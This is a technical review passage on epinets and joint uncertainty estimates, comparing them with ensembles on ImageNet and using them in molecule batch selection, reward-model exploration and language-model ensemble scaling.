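Osband and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers for 90 passes through the training images. They then froze each one and trained an epinet on it for 9 passes, with an index of 30 components and five index values per step. The epinet's trainable part had one hidden layer of 50 units. Its prior function combined a random network of the same design with 30 small convolutional networks that received the image directly. For comparison, they trained 100 separate ResNet-50s and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and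 100 networks.

Assuming that every ensemble member also trained for 90 passes, the costs compare as follows:

| | 100 ResNet-50s | One ResNet-50 with an epinet |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training images | 9,000 | 99 |
| Stored weights, in ResNet-50s | 100 | less than 2 |
| Operations per prediction, in ResNet-50s | 100 | less than 2 |

The last row includes 1,000 index samples, which together took less than half of the total operations.

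The epinet beat the 100-member ensemble by a wide margin on joint log loss, measured on dyadic batches of ten labels. Its marginal predictions were about as good as those of the ResNet it was attached to. Ensembles improved marginal predictions, but a larger ResNet with the same number of weights improved them more. The paper plots the losses without listing their values, so the ranking is clearer than the exact gaps. The results were similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and when the team randomly cropped and flipped the repeated photographs.

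Two models with equally good marginal predictions can have very different joint losses on dyadic batches. If the marginal log loss is 0.8, a model that treats the ten labels as independent has a joint loss of about 8, while a model that becomes certain of each photograph's label after seeing it once has a joint loss of 1.6.

Dyadic scores are known to be biased towards treating labels as noise-free, and two other results suggest that this bias matters on ImageNet. Sharpening the epinet's predictions after training improved its joint loss much more than its marginal loss. A heteroscedastic classifier, which models label noise that varies between inputs, came close to the 100-member ensemble on joint loss. Both results could also reflect real epistemic uncertainty.

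MC dropout had a noticeably lower joint loss than a single ResNet. But it needed ten passes through the network and did worse than an ensemble that used similar compute for prediction. The comparison did not include Bayes by Backprop or SGMCMC, so it can't show whether their ranking on the Neural Testbed carries over to ImageNet.

The ensemble members had no prior functions, although these had greatly improved ensembles in the team's other experiments. The comparison shows that an epinet beats a plain ensemble with far less computation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the epinet's architecture from that of its prior function. Performance also fell quickly when the prior scale was too large, so the scale has to be chosen carefully.

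The number of index samples can vary with the available computation. Even a few samples gave a lower joint loss than the ResNet, and the loss was still falling beyond 1,000 samples. Some of that fall is probably due to sampling bias in the joint loss estimates.

### Unfamiliar and corrupted photographs

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested the same trained networks on three harder image collections, with ensembles of up to 30 networks. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ImageNet-C contains images with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

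On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the epinet's joint log loss was again much lower than that of the ResNets and ensembles. Its other improvements were small. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed below 10%, and its marginal log loss on corrupted images was no better than the base network's. The lower joint loss reflects more suitable dependence between predictions for repeated photographs, so a model can have a good joint score and still classify very poorly.

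None of the classes the models can predict is correct for the images in ImageNet-O, so the team tested whether low confidence could identify these unfamiliar objects. The epinet did better than the ResNets and ensembles, but not much better than random guessing. The ResNets and ensembles were, on average, more confident on these objects than on ordinary test photographs.

The ensemble had a disadvantage on ImageNet-A because all its members were ResNet-50s and the photographs had been selected to fool that architecture. Lu and colleagues evaluated existing networks without retraining them, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

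### Choosing batches of molecules

Drug developers make and test molecules in batches, and a batch of near-duplicates wastes tests if their shared design fails. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, a 2025 paper from Terray Therapeutics, uses epinets to choose batches. The inputs are 768 numbers per molecule, produced by a model trained on chemical data.

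Its main change is to train the prior function before any real measurements are available. The team draws random functions from a Gaussian process, transforms their values to have the skewed, bounded distribution typical of laboratory measurements, and trains the prior network to reproduce one function for each index. It then freezes that network and trains the rest of the epinet on real data.

The paper measured the quality of joint predictions directly, but only on synthetic functions with 1 to 64 input dimensions. The epinets had nearly the same marginal log loss, while joint log loss was best with the pretrained prior. This supports DeepMind's finding that the prior function matters mainly for joint predictions. However, the test functions came from the same process as the pretraining functions, which gave the pretrained prior an advantage it would not have on real problems.

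The larger tests measured only which molecules the method found. In one, the pool had 46,000 compounds, including 13,201 published inhibitors of EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers. The rest were invented compounds with simulated potencies. Starting from 100 compounds, each method chose 25 more in each of 50 rounds. The average potency of the ten best compounds found, as a fraction of the maximum in the pool, was:

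| Model and selection rule | Potency after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 |
| Single network, highest predictions | 0.869 |
| Epinet with a simple random prior, expected best in batch | 0.897 |
| Epinet with a pretrained prior, expected best in batch | 0.913 |

Potency is on a logarithmic scale, so the compounds chosen by the last method worked at about a third of the concentration needed for those chosen by the single network. The pretrained prior improved on the simple one under the same selection rule, but the comparison with the single network changes both the model and the rule. The simulated potencies also came from a Gaussian process similar to the one used for pretraining, which may have helped the pretrained prior. Isolating the value of dependence between predictions would require comparing the epinet with a version that has the same marginals but independent predictions.

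A second test used 50,000 compounds from the company's own screening. Reducing the number of joint samples from 5,000 to 10 made the search less efficient. A ten-member ensemble can provide only ten samples, whereas the epinet produced 5,000 for every compound in 13 seconds on one GPU. This test shows that drawing many samples is useful in practice, but it did not measure the quality of the joint predictions on real compounds.

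### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. A reward model learns to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Its uncertainty can help developers decide which pairs of answers to show people next.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added 100 small networks, or heads, to a 9-billion-weight reward model based on Google's Gemma. Each head had its own prior function and learned from the shared model's features without changing that model. Together, the heads increased the number of weights by well under 5%.

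For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm selected the pair for which the heads disagreed most about which answer a person would choose. This disagreement depends on the joint prediction of the two answers' scores, because it changes with their correlation. If each score has a variance of 1 across the heads, their difference has a variance of 2 when the scores are independent, but only 0.2 when their correlation is 0.9. In one example, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

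With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard training on 200,000. Unlike standard training, it also updated both models continuously. Continuous updating without the uncertainty estimates also did much better than standard training, so the estimates account for only part of the tenfold reduction in choices. A larger model simulated the human choices. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation. They measured how often the simulated judge preferred the trained model's answers, not joint log loss.

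*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a simpler approach that also trains several heads on a pretrained language model but reports a mean and standard deviation for each answer separately. These numbers don't show how the scores of two answers vary together. They can also be misleading, because adding a constant to all of one head's scores doesn't change its predicted choices. Two heads that differ only by a constant of 10 agree on every pair of answers, yet the standard deviation of each answer's score is 7.1. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to prevent this. Using differences between scores also avoids the problem, because the constant cancels.

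### Other language-model work

*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) attaches an epinet to BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and labels the texts on which the model is most uncertain. This requires good uncertainty estimates for one text at a time. By contrast, *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* measures joint log loss directly, on dyadic batches of ten.

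The most extensive recent evidence on ensembles of language models concerns marginal predictions. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much lower the log loss is for the ensemble's combined prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) than for its members on average. This improvement is zero if the members all agree. It is proportional to the number of weights raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so a tenfold increase in model size reduces it by 17% to 37%.

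In Delphi, a family of models that differ only in their random seeds, a tenfold increase in size cuts the improvement from ensembling by 37% and the avoidable error that remains after ensembling by 53%. Ensembling therefore removes a larger share of the avoidable error as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that at large sizes, several models can compete with one model that has the same total number of weights. On ImageNet, however, using extra weights for a larger ResNet improved marginal predictions more than using them for an ensemble.

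Members that share more of their training before separating disagree less, and the reduction follows another power law. Ensembles that save compute by starting from one trained language model and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights for each member may therefore disagree too little. Epinets and reward-model heads also share one base network, although their prior functions add disagreement that does not depend on separate training. But if the shared features omit a distinction that matters, heads that receive only those features cannot recover it, and their agreement can make the joint prediction too confident.
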